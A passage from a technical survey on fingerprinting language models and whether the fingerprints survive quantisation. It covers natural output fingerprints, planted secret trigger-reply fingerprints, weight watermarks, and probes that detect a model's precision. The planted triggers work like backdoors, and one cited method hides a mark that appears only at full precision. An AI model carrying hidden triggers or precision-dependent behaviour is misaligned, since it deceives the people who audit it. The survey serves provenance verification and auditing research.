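An investigator can also ask ordinary questions and count the answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip. He wrote each request in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 questions in total, and sent most of them 30 times at temperature 1. When he asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53.

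For each question, Bruckner compared two models' answer frequencies, *p* and *q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*r*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*r*), where *r* = (*p* + *q*)/2

It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the models have no answer in common. If one model always says "heads" and another says "heads" half the time, the value is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average of these values over all the questions.

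Bruckner then split each model's answers into two halves and tested whether the distance could distinguish matching halves from halves that came from different models. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With only eight questions, they were 10.6%.

These trials compared each model with itself, so the 7.3% doesn't measure errors in recognising quantised copies. The closest evidence comes from models that two providers offered under the same name. The median distance between the two providers' versions was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Some of the providers may have quantised the models, but differences in software or settings could also have increased the distance.

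In principle, answer frequencies should survive moderate rounding, because they change gradually. Suppose a model answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. A shift of 0.25 between the two logits changes this to 66% and 34%, a divergence of 0.003. A shift of 1 changes it to 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.036. The median divergence between two halves of the same model's answers to one question was 0.075, so sampling noise would hide both shifts. This would make a lineage test more reliable but a configuration test less so.

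### How the reply changes when the prompt does

Two models can give similar replies to one prompt by coincidence. Some methods therefore change the prompt slightly and compare how each model's reply changes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, justify this with a simplified network unit whose output is Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W the weight and K a constant. Its slope with respect to the input is W f′(WX + K). The weight appears there directly as a factor, whereas in the output the function f can squash it. Their method, ZeroPrint, estimates this slope from text:

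1. It takes two pieces of unfinished code and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones.
2. It asks the model to complete each of the ten prompts 20 times.
3. A separate model turns every prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's meaning.
4. ZeroPrint fits a matrix that predicts the change in the reply's embedding from the change in the prompt's.
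5. The fingerprint is the average of the two matrices, and the correlation between two models' fingerprints measures their similarity.

ZeroPrint fits each matrix of about 590,000 entries to only four changes, so the estimate is very rough. Raising the number of variants from four to 14 increased the AUC from 0.720 to 0.778.

In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare the changes without fitting a matrix. They swap neighbouring letters in five words of a prompt, then subtract the average embedding of the replies to the original prompt from that of the replies to the altered one. Four prompts with four variants each give 16 changes. They scale each change to length one and subtract the average of all 16, which removes whatever the changes have in common. The score is the average dot product between one model's changes and the other's for the same variants.

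SetPrint's AUC was 0.776 on the models in LeaFBench. When Han and colleagues shuffled one model's changes so that they no longer lined up with the other's, the AUC fell to 0.494, about chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, SetPrint found 40.3% of related pairs and ZeroPrint found 36.6%, so both would miss most copies at that threshold. Neither paper gives a separate score for LeaFBench's quantised models.

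### Where a repeated token leads

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, tested a natural fingerprint at eight and four bits. The method gives a model the same token twice and records the most likely next token. If the next token is the same as the repeated one, the repeated token is a fixed point. Otherwise, the next token is the repeated token's destination. The method uses no sampling, so repeated runs on the same set-up give identical results.

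The main comparison covers 3,355 words and symbols that are single tokens in all 19 models tested. Agreement between two models is the share of these tokens that have the same destination in both, excluding fixed points. For 10 of the 12 models with a relative in the set (83.3%), the model with the highest agreement was from the same family, compared with 13.9% expected by chance.

| Comparison | Agreement |
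|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.9004 |
| Pythia-410M and a version trained without duplicate documents | 0.6353 |
| Pythia-410M and single models from three other families | 0.34–0.39 |
| Original and 4-bit copy, groups of 128 weights | 0.1812 |
| Original and 4-bit copy, one scale per output channel | 0.0098 |

At eight bits, rounding changed the map less than removing duplicates from the training text did. At four bits with one scale per channel, only about 33 of some 3,350 destinations stayed the same. Using one scale for each group of 128 weights helped, but the four-bit copy still agreed with its original less than Pythia-410M agreed with models from other families. A test based on this map could therefore have pointed to the wrong parent model.

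The comparison with other families is approximate because it uses a slightly longer list of 3,471 words and symbols, although the Pythia pair scored almost the same on both lists. Vera Zúñiga also doesn't name the model behind the quantisation figures. The Pythia models in the study are small, with 70 million to a billion weights, and all the copies used round-to-nearest. A larger model or a calibrated method might do better.

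The map can be unstable even without quantisation. When Vera Zúñiga switched eight models from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, agreement ranged from 0.201 in Pythia-70M to 0.978 in another model. A repeated token gives a model little context, so for many tokens the leading destinations are probably nearly tied.

### Confident answers and misleading counts

Keeping only the tokens whose destination wins by a wide margin removed the noise from 16-bit arithmetic, but it also removed the fingerprint. At the main threshold, agreement rose to 0.9983 between the same weights at two precisions and to 0.9981 between Pythia-410M and the version trained without duplicates. Two separately trained models therefore looked about as similar as two runs of one model, because the remaining tokens were the ones on which both models already agreed.

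LLMPrint has the same trade-off. The Pythia pair is an especially hard case because the two models share a design and most of their training text, so the filter might still separate less similar models. Vera Zúñiga applied the filter only to 16-bit noise, not to 4-bit rounding.

Vera Zúñiga first planned to use the fixed points as the fingerprint, giving each token a 1 if it was a fixed point and a 0 if not. The original Pythia-410M had only eight fixed points among the 3,471 tokens on the list, and the four-bit copy had lost all of them. The two fingerprints still matched on 99.8% of their bits, because the other 3,463 were 0 in both. Any model with no fixed points on the list, related or not, would have scored just as well.

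The same problem affects comparisons between unrelated models. The number of bits that differed between two models correlated at 0.91 with their total number of fixed points, so it mostly measured how many fixed points they had rather than whether they shared them. A better measure is the share of the original's fixed points that a copy keeps, which was zero here.

### Fingerprints that survive at four bits

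TOPF, a method from Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, works with long replies instead of single tokens:

1. It sends the suspect model 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks.
2. It feeds each reply to the original model and three unrelated reference models, and records the probability that each of them gives to every token.
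3. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a list of numbers.
4. The suspect's score is high if its list is close to the original's typical list and further from those of the reference models.

TOPF doesn't require the suspect model to reproduce the original model's reply. If their fifth words differ, the original model scores the sixth word given the suspect's own text, so one changed word doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

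Yang and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made with the bitsandbytes software. They measured how much more strongly each suspect model's token probabilities correlated with the original's than with the closest reference model's. The difference was 0.421 for the original itself, 0.410 for the quantised copy and 0.087 for independent models. Fine-tuning reduced the difference more than quantisation did, to 0.363.

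TOPF's AUC for the quantised copy was 1.000, but the test included just one quantised copy of that model, so the result means only that this copy scored higher than every unrelated model. ZeroPrint scored 0.886 on the same copy. SEF, a simpler method that compares the style of replies, also scored 1.000, although Shao and colleagues measured its AUC at only 0.581 across all of LeaFBench.

In *SIF*, Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026) fingerprint models that describe images. They change an image's pixels very slightly so that the original model's description still fits the picture but uses more words from a secret list covering half the vocabulary. If an ordinary 100-word description would contain about 50 listed words, one with 65 is three standard deviations above average. While searching for these pixel changes, they also disturb the model's activations in the most harmful direction, to help the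 fingerprint survive changes such as rounding.

The table shows the share of fingerprint prompts that still worked on copies quantised with bitsandbytes. It includes ProFLingo, which Zhao and colleagues tested on the same models.

| Model and method | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIF | 89% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ProFLingo | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SIF | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ProFLingo | 95% | 78% |

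Even 49% is strong evidence if unrelated models almost never match. SIF had no matches on four unrelated models for each original. But Zhao and colleagues had set each prompt's threshold above the scores of unrelated models, which may partly explain the lack of matches.

### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because the methods require different things of a copy. For the repeated-token map, the copy must pick the same top token from the entire vocabulary. For LLMPrint it only has to rank two words in the right order, and for SIF it has to use enough words from a long list. TOPF uses the probabilities, which can stay similar even when the top token changes. These methods can tolerate many small errors, whereas a nine-token RAFP reply fails if any token changes. With an independent 5% risk per token, only 63% of such replies would survive.

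Whether a habit survives also depends on how strongly the model prefers its top token to the second choice. Much of an ordinary reply is easy to predict, so the original and the quantised copy will usually agree on the next token. A repeated token gives the model no such context, and the output it leads to can change even between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

Calibration might improve the repeated-token result, as Vera Zúñiga suggests, but it can't explain the success of TOPF and SIF. Their quantised copies came from bitsandbytes, which, like the plain method in Vera Zúñiga's tests, doesn't use sample text. Bitsandbytes should still round more accurately than that method, because it uses small groups, usually of 64 weights, and unevenly spaced levels.

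Model size may explain some of the difference, since TOPF and SIF used models with at least 7 billion weights. Larger Pythia models were also less sensitive to 16-bit arithmetic. But GPT-Neo-125M was more stable than Pythia-1B, and LLMPrint recognised nine of ten quantised copies of SmolLM2-135M. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are about the same size, and Zhao and colleagues quantised both with the same software, yet the fingerprints survived much better in Qwen2.5-VL.

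The methods that scored perfectly on LeaFBench's quantised models in the previous section compared weights or numerical outputs, and their scores combine different bit-widths, so those scores don't show whether a model's natural habits of output survive low precision. Nobody has yet tested the repeated-token map and a method such as TOPF on the same 4-bit copy. Such a test would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fingerprint and how much from the rounding.

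### Do collapsed models become alike?

Like TokenPrint, tests based on replies could falsely match unrelated models whose output has collapsed into the same common tokens. None of these studies compared two collapsed models, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

Vera Zúñiga's 4-bit copy moved away from its original's destinations, but the agreement score doesn't show where it moved to. Two models that sent every token to "the" would agree perfectly, so a shared common destination can inflate the score. One safeguard is to leave out each model's most common destination. When Vera Zúñiga did this while sorting the full-precision models by architecture, accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, so a shared destination had contributed a little even at full precision.

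LLMPrint's result for a collapsed model would depend on how the software handles ties. Under the published rule, a bit is 1 if the first word appears at least as often as the second. A collapsed model that never produced either word would therefore match on every prompt where the original prefers the first word, which is the preference GCG optimises for. However, unrelated models differed from the original on 86% of bits, far more than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the software may count such ties as mismatches. In that case, a collapsed copy would appear unrelated to the original.

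SIF could produce false matches. If "the" were on the secret list, a model that repeated "the" 100 times would use only listed words, and its count of them would be ten standard deviations above average. Zhao and colleagues vary the list between prompts, and each list covers half the vocabulary. An unrelated model that had collapsed into repetition could therefore match on about half the prompts, roughly as often as the real 4-bit copy of LLaVA.

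## Do fingerprints planted by the owner survive low precision?

Natural fingerprints involve a trade-off, because the answers a model gives by a wide margin are often ones that other models give too. An owner who plants a fingerprint can avoid this by choosing a reply that no other model would give, then training the model until it gives that reply almost every time. But rounding the weights may undo this training.

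### Secret questions with fixed replies

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, plant and check a set of secret questions as follows:

1. The owner writes ten secret questions, using either random tokens or ordinary words on unusual subjects.
2. She lists 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, she puts the question and both lists through a hash function, which turns them into a long number that looks random. The last byte of the number picks one of the 256 replies.
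4. She fine-tunes the model to answer each question with its reply. Some training examples add random tokens or different system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model. Others keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.
5. She stops when every reply has a probability of at least 90%.
6. To test a suspect model, she asks it the ten questions. Two correct replies count as a match.

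Without the hash, someone could ask another company's model ten questions, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The hash makes this impractical because it determines which replies count, and changing one question changes which replies count for all ten.

Unmarked models gave the chosen replies with a probability below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an unmarked model would pass the test about once in 22,000 attempts, while a marked model with a 90% success rate on each question would pass more than 99.99% of the time. Because the threshold is low, a marked model could still pass after quantisation damaged its fingerprint. If quantisation cut the success rate on each question to 50%, and the questions failed independently, the copy would pass 98.9% of the time. At 20%, it would pass 62% of the time.

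Russinovich and colleagues tested quantisation only at eight bits (INT8). The probability of the chosen replies fell by less than 0.5% in most models and by less than 2.5% in all of them.

### How rounding can undo the training

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and a small change may fall inside one rounding step. In the first section's example, the third weight was 0.12. Suppose planting a fingerprint raises it to 0.14 and leaves the largest weight, which sets the step, at 0.9.

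| Bit-width | Step | 0.12 rounds to | 0.14 rounds to | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0071 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.021 |
| 4 bits | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At eight bits almost the whole change survives, but at four bits this weight rounds to the value it would have had without the fingerprint. Rounding to four bits enlarges the change in some other weights. For example, a weight that rises from 0.18 to 0.20 crosses the boundary between two 4-bit levels, so its rounded value jumps from 0.129 to 0.257.

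These jumps can make up for the lost changes. If the weights lie evenly between the levels, raising them all by 0.02 pushes about 16% of them over a boundary. Each of those moves by 0.129, so the average change is still 0.02. Across 10,000 weights, the changes total 200 before rounding and about 200, give or take 5, afterwards. A fingerprint could therefore survive at four bits if many weights share it, but could disappear if it is in only a handful.

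Crude 2-bit rounding is worse because its boundaries lie two standard deviations from zero, where there are few weights if they follow a bell curve. By the same calculation, only about 43% of the average change would remain. Rounding all the other weights also adds much more noise at two bits, so the fingerprint must be stronger to survive.

A trained reply starts with a wide margin. If its first token has a probability of 90%, that token's logit is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, above any other. By the earlier formula, rounding noise would flip such a token 1.4% of the time if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 14% of the time if it had a standard deviation of 2.

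Research on machine unlearning, in which a model is fine-tuned to forget certain texts, shows that rounding can reverse training. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which 4-bit quantisation brought the forgotten texts back. The unlearning had moved weights by less than the gap between two levels, so rounding undid the change. An owner who adds a fingerprint at the end of development takes a similar risk, because the fingerprint may also depend on small changes to the weights.

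### Results at eight and four bits

*CTCC* (2025) compares four fingerprints on the same models. Its own method teaches the model a rule instead of a list of prompts, which is to give a secret reply when a user's second message contradicts the first. For example, a user might say they dislike drinking water and then say they drank three bottles. About half of the 95 test conversations were new to the model.

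Instructional Fingerprinting (2024) uses scrambled text as its prompts, all with the same reply. The comparison also includes Chain & Hash, and ProFLingo, which is a natural fingerprint that relies on optimised prompts. The planted fingerprints all used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the share of prompts that worked at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The paper's results label the copies by bit-width, not quantisation method.

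| Fingerprint | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| CTCC | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 99% |
| Chain & Hash | 90 / 100 / 90% | 90 / 90 / 90% | 100 / 100 / 70% |
| ProFLingo | 100 / 100 / 90% | 92 / 92 / 73% | not tested |

Chain & Hash used only ten questions, so a ten-point change in its success rate reflects one question. Its worst result, seven correct replies out of ten, is far above the two it needs. Small changes to the prompts did more harm than rounding. Disturbing 5% of the input cut its success on Llama-3-8B to 36%.

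Planted fingerprints can still fail at four bits if the test is too strict. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, tested Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Both methods worked in every run with an 8-bit floating-point format. With 4-bit bitsandbytes quantisation, Instructional Fingerprinting worked in all five runs on each model. Scalable Fingerprinting worked in all five runs on Llama-3.2-1B, one of five on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen2.5-3B.

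Instructional Fingerprinting required one correct reply out of eight. Scalable Fingerprinting used 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly unusual answers, and its formula required at least 401 exact matches. Its replies can run to several sentences, and one changed token spoils a match. A copy could therefore have kept as many as 400 replies intact and still failed the test.

### Knowledge editing at three bits

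Knowledge editing changes what a model says about a particular fact and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) used it to plant fingerprints. Their prompts mixed classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and all had the same reply.

They compared four ways of planting the reply. LoRA changed the attention weights in every layer, and FT-M fine-tuned one matrix in a single layer. RLEdit, which uses a second neural network to work out how the weights should change, and UltraEdit, another editing method, both changed the same 12 matrices. The table gives the share of ten prompts that worked, first for Llama-3.2-3B and then for Qwen3-8B. All four fingerprints worked on every prompt before quantisation.

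| Quantisation | LoRA | FT-M | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4, 4 bits | 70 / 80% | 40 / 100% | 80 / 100% | 90 / 100% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100 / 90% | 100 / 90% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 100 / 90% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 50% | 100 / 100% |
| HQQ, 3 bits | 0 / 0% | 60 / 60% | 100 / 30% | 70 / 30% |
| SqueezeLLM, 3 bits | 80 / 60% | 100 / 0% | 80 / 10% | 30 / 80% |
| GuidedQuant, 3 bits | 20 / 10% | 100 / 0% | 100 / 70% | 40 / 40% |

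The paper's summary highlights the Llama result with 3-bit HQQ, a method that sets its rounding from the weights without sample text. RLEdit's fingerprint survived completely, while LoRA's disappeared. But FT-M, also a form of fine-tuning, kept 60% of its replies, and on Qwen3-8B it did better than RLEdit. The results show that a planted fingerprint can survive 3-bit quantisation, but not that editing always beats fine-tuning.

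Each test used only ten prompts, so small differences mean little. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The difference between 0% and 100% is too large for chance to explain, but each result comes from a single planted fingerprint, so planting another with the same method might give a different result.

A model's overall performance is a poor guide to whether its fingerprint survives. The Llama copy with the LoRA fingerprint kept only 20% of the secret replies with 3-bit GuidedQuant and 80% with 3-bit SqueezeLLM, even though it predicted text better with GuidedQuant (a perplexity of 13.7, against 14.9 with SqueezeLLM).

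Li, Yi and colleagues suggest that LoRA's fingerprint is fragile because its changes are spread so widely, but their results only partly support this. UltraEdit edits the same matrices as RLEdit, yet on Llama at three bits it did worse with all three quantisation methods. The size and direction of the changes probably matter too, as well as their location. Changes spread thinly can survive on average, as the calculation above shows, but rounding noise may still outweigh them.

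### A signal spread over many replies

If quantisation has erased a model's planted reply to a question, repeating the question doesn't help much. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore plant a weak statistical preference across all of a model's answers on one subject or in one language. Their main experiments use French.

The preference comes from a text watermark. At each step, it uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" tokens (25%) and "red" tokens (the rest). It then adds 4 to the logit of every green token. For French text, the researchers train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, so that it favours green tokens without any extra software. For other text, they train it to keep its original probabilities.

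Adding 4 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by *e*⁴, or about 55. This raises the combined probability of the green tokens from 25% to 95%, but if the model is 99.9% sure of a red token, it raises it only from 0.1% to about 5%. The watermark therefore works best where the model has many reasonable ways to continue, and the researchers needed more replies to detect it in mathematics than in French.

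To test a suspect model, the owner sends it up to 1,000 French prompts, joins the replies together and counts the green tokens. If *g* is their share and *n* is the number of tokens, the score is approximately

z = (*g* − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*)

In an unmarked model, z follows a standard bell curve, and the owner declares a match above 3.09, which an unmarked model would exceed once in 1,000 tests. Suppose rounding has weakened the preference until only 27% of tokens are green. A single reply of 200 tokens then gives a score of 0.65, well below the threshold. Ten replies give 2.1 and a hundred give 6.5. The score grows with the square root of the amount of text, so the owner can make up for a weaker signal by asking more questions. The real test needs somewhat more text, because it counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

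The watermark passed all five runs on each of the three models, both in the 8-bit floating-point format and with 4-bit bitsandbytes. Instructional Fingerprinting did too, so these results don't show that the watermark is better at surviving quantisation. The watermark did better after other changes, such as fine-tuning, where the older method often failed. But it also lowered another model's average rating of Llama-3.1-8B's French replies from 6.90 to 4.82 out of 10.

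Gloaguen and colleagues did not test below four bits. A working 3-bit or 2-bit copy might keep enough of the preference that pooling would reveal it. A collapsed copy that repeated one word would provide almost no evidence, because the test ignores repeated pairs. It would probably escape detection, but would be unlikely to cause the false match that repetition could produce with SIF.

### Marks in the rounded weights

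An owner who releases a quantised model can add the fingerprint after rounding. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) does this by moving selected weights up or down by one quantisation step. In the 4-bit example, the stored integers are 7, −2, 1 and 0. Changing −2 to −3 moves the second weight from −0.257 to −0.386.

A change this large can damage the model, so EmMark favours weights that are far from zero and in channels with large activations. It then uses a secret random seed to choose among the candidates. To read the fingerprint, the owner needs the suspect model's weights and her own unmarked copy. She subtracts her copy's weights from the suspect's at the secret positions and compares the pattern of +1s and −1s with the one she planted.

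EmMark marked 300 weights in each 8-bit layer and 40 in each 4-bit layer, in models with 125 million to 70 billion weights. The 8-bit models came from SmoothQuant and LLM.int8(), and the 4-bit ones from AWQ. EmMark recovered every mark without making the models worse. The chance of matching 40 random signs is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. At four bits, marks in random positions raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity from 14.61 to 27.88, while marks in the positions EmMark chose left it at 14.61.

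SpecMark, an older method designed for full-precision weights, recovered nothing from the same models. It makes many small changes to the weights, and a change smaller than one quantisation step cannot alter a stored integer.

EmMark's marks belong to one quantised release, so a new 4-bit copy made from the full-precision weights will not have them. Rounding a marked copy again could also remove many of them. For example, a 3-bit step is 7/3 times as large as a 4-bit step, so if the weights lay evenly between the new levels, only about 43% of the one-step changes would cross a boundary. Going from eight bits to four would leave about 6%. The remaining marks might still be enough to detect across hundreds of layers, but Zhang and Koushanfar did not test this.

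### A mark that disappears at eight bits

Rounding can also be used to hide a fingerprint. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization*, planted one that appears when a model runs at 32 bits and disappears when it runs at eight. They wanted to let developers release a model that works normally only when quantised.

Their method lets training move each weight only within the range that rounds to the same 8-bit integer. In the example, 0.12 is 16.9 steps from zero and rounds to 17. The method keeps the weight between 16.6 and 17.4 steps, or about 0.118 to 0.123. It also fixes the largest weight in each row, because the step size depends on it. After rounding, the marked model is identical to the unmarked one.

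The 32-bit version of the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo showed the mark on every test text, while the 8-bit copy never did. The 32-bit version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA showed it on 81% of texts, and the 8-bit copy again behaved normally. Training without the limits also planted the mark but changed the 8-bit model's answers on every text.

This is a planted configuration fingerprint. If a customer knows that a provider started from the marked release, normal answers are evidence that the provider has quantised it, but not proof, because further training might also have removed the mark. The guarantee covers only the rounding method the researchers planned for. A different scale or set of levels would move the rounding boundaries, and some of the changes could then survive.

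### What memorised text adds

Models also memorise text that nobody meant as a fingerprint. To study this, Kapelinski and Kreutz invented 100 business emails, each with a random reference number, account number and date. They repeated each one between 3 and 100 times among 3,000 real emails and fine-tuned five models on the mixture. They gave each model the opening of an invented email and checked whether it continued with the right ten-character reference number.

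On Llama-3.2-1B, the 4-bit copies made with AWQ and GPTQ reproduced none of the numbers. The Q4_K_M copy, which Kapelinski and Kreutz made without sample text, reproduced 5.3% of them. An 8-bit copy reproduced about as much as the original. The AWQ copies of the other models also reproduced the fewest emails, and those with 3 to 7 billion weights lost little accuracy. A model can therefore lose some of its exact recall but keep its general ability.

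Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute the difference to calibration, which pushes more of the rounding error into channels that help predict rare tokens. This fits the earlier suggestion that calibrated methods might preserve replies to rare prompts less well. AWQ also uses fewer bits per weight than Q4_K_M (about 4.25 versus 4.7), but the researchers conclude that calibration matters more.

Calibration doesn't erase every planted reply, though. All ten replies planted with LoRA survived AWQ in Llama-3.2-3B, and nine of ten survived in Qwen3-8B. A fingerprint is easier to keep than a random reference number because the owner can train the model on one short reply until it is nearly certain to give it. To reproduce a reference number, the model has to get several unpredictable tokens right in a row, after seeing some of the emails only a few times.

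Membership inference uses a model's outputs or internal values to judge whether a particular example was in the training data, which requires less than exact recall. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tested it on image and tabular models, using six quantisation methods that rounded both weights and activations. For one image model, a typical attack was right 87.1% of the time at full precision and between 69.3% and 86.3% at four bits, depending on the quantisation method. At eight bits, quantisation made almost no difference.

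At two bits, the attacks did little better than guessing against most of the copies. Many of those copies had also stopped classifying images properly, with accuracy falling by as much as 95%. The 2-bit results therefore can't show whether models lose memory before ability, and they may not apply to a language model that still works at two bits. Planted fingerprints have been tested directly only down to three bits.

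## Does quantisation leave a mark of its own, and can the model read it?

A planted fingerprint helps an owner find out where a copy came from. A customer who wants to know whether a provider has quantised a model needs a configuration fingerprint, which rounding might leave without anybody planting it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) looks for such a mark and tests whether models can use it to report their own precision. The title refers to a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment.

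The experiments compared the 16-bit originals of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B with copies whose weights had been rounded to eight and four bits. The main copies came from GPTQ with a group size of 128. Others came from AWQ, round-to-nearest, and GPTQ with group sizes of 64 and 256.

### Finding the mark with a linear probe

A hidden state is the content of the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and computes a score for each possible label *k*:

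score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here the labels are 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the probe picks the one with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w*ₖ and the constants *b*ₖ but does not change the language model. A probe can only multiply and add, so when it succeeds, the hidden state must contain the information in a simple form.

Izawa and colleagues gave the same 3,000 questions to each original and its two main GPTQ copies. They trained the probes on 2,100 of the questions and tested them on 450 others. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, the probes did no better than guessing before the first layer, where the three versions were still identical. Just after the first layer, they were right almost 100% of the time. Accuracy stayed near 100% through the middle layers and above 80% in the final third. When the researchers averaged the hidden states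 over the whole prompt, the probes were right about 70% to 90% of the time.

They then asked whether quantisation changes the length of the hidden state or its direction. Multiplying every number in the list by 1.1 changes only the length, while swapping two unequal numbers changes only the direction. A probe given only the length reached about 60% in the middle layers and fell to chance in the deep ones. When they scaled every hidden state to the same length, leaving only the direction to vary, the probe did as well as it had on the unscaled states, so the mark is mainly in the direction.

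Rounding could explain this. If a layer has weights W and its rounded copy has weights Ŵ, an input *x* produces an error of (Ŵ − W)*x*. The layer's inputs vary with the text, but their average, *x̄*, is usually not zero. The errors therefore share the component (Ŵ − W)*x̄*, which shifts every hidden state in the same direction.

A tiny shared shift is easy to detect across thousands of numbers. Suppose it moves each of the 4,096 numbers by 0.05 standard deviations, and the numbers otherwise vary independently. A probe that used one number could tell the copy from the original 51% of the time. With all of them combined, the two versions are 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 standard deviations apart, and the probe would be right about 95% of the time. This is how a probe can identify an 8-bit copy even though Duan found no damaged features at that bit-width. The shift may also be especially easy to detect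 at the last token, because chat prompts usually end with the same marker, which makes the inputs there more alike.

In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a similar mark below four bits. They trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B in nine llama.cpp formats, from 32-bit floating point down to q2_K, which is nominally two bits. The probes identified the coarse formats almost perfectly at every layer. They were much worse at telling apart the three floating-point formats, one at 32 bits and two at 16, which have virtually the same weights and differ only in their arithmetic. Accuracy among those three was 60% at the first layer and no better than chance by the middle of the network.

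### How much of the mark reaches the text?

Izawa and colleagues next looked for the mark in the models' replies. They fed replies from all three versions into the 16-bit original and trained a probe on its average hidden state over each reply. Accuracy was just below 40% in every model, against 33.3% for guessing. In Gemma's best layer, the probe correctly identified 36.7% of the 16-bit replies, 29.8% of the 8-bit ones and 47.6% of the 4-bit ones.

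Their conclusion that the text lacks a distinguishing signal is slightly too strong. Gemma's three figures average 38.0% over 1,350 replies. If the replies were independent, the standard deviation from guessing would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the average is more than three standard deviations above chance. Similarly, a classifier in *From Text to Source* (2023) separated quantised from unquantised models' text 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither result is much use for judging a single reply, though a weak signal can add up over many.

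Training helped in some tasks. Izawa and colleagues fine-tuned each 16-bit original for three tasks: naming the bit-width behind a single reply, picking the reply with a given bit-width from a pair, and picking it from a set with one reply from each version. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Task | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% |
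| Choose from two texts | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% |
| Choose from three texts | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% |

With three texts to choose from, the trained models picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but they kept confusing the other two. A model that always found the 4-bit text and guessed between the others would score 67%, so the observed 61% to 63% is close to the highest score expected from recognising the 4-bit text alone.

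Izawa and colleagues interpret this as an ability to recognise degraded text by comparison, but the model may simply have chosen the odd one out. They generated the replies at temperature 0, where an 8-bit copy probably stays close to the original for longer than a 4-bit copy does. They discarded refusals, broken or repetitive replies, and questions on which all three replies were identical, but not questions on which only two matched. A model could therefore find the 4-bit text without detecting any loss of quality. That shortcut doesn't work with two texts, which may be why the scores for pairs were only a little above chance. An investigator with one unknown reply has no matching set of replies to compare it with.

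### Asking the model

Quantisation marks the hidden states a model computes with, so the model might be able to report its precision when asked. Izawa and colleagues asked each version whether anyone had modified it, whether it used quantised weights, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They worded each question in 240 ways and changed the order of the options, because models often favour options in a particular position.

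The 8-bit copies answered much like the originals. At four bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantised, but the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The answers also varied widely between quantisation methods. Some copies were badly damaged, so changes in their answers are hard to interpret. For example, round-to-nearest at four bits cut Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 69.1% to 25.8%. Showing the models a sample of their own writing first did not consistently help.

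Other groups have found much the same:

- Dai and Fan made two unmodified models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, choose among nine formats. Both were right 11.5% of the time, which is about chance, and they mostly chose 32-bit or 16-bit floating point whatever the true format.
- Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models directly about their size and quantisation. Fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded, and the models often refused or invented a value.
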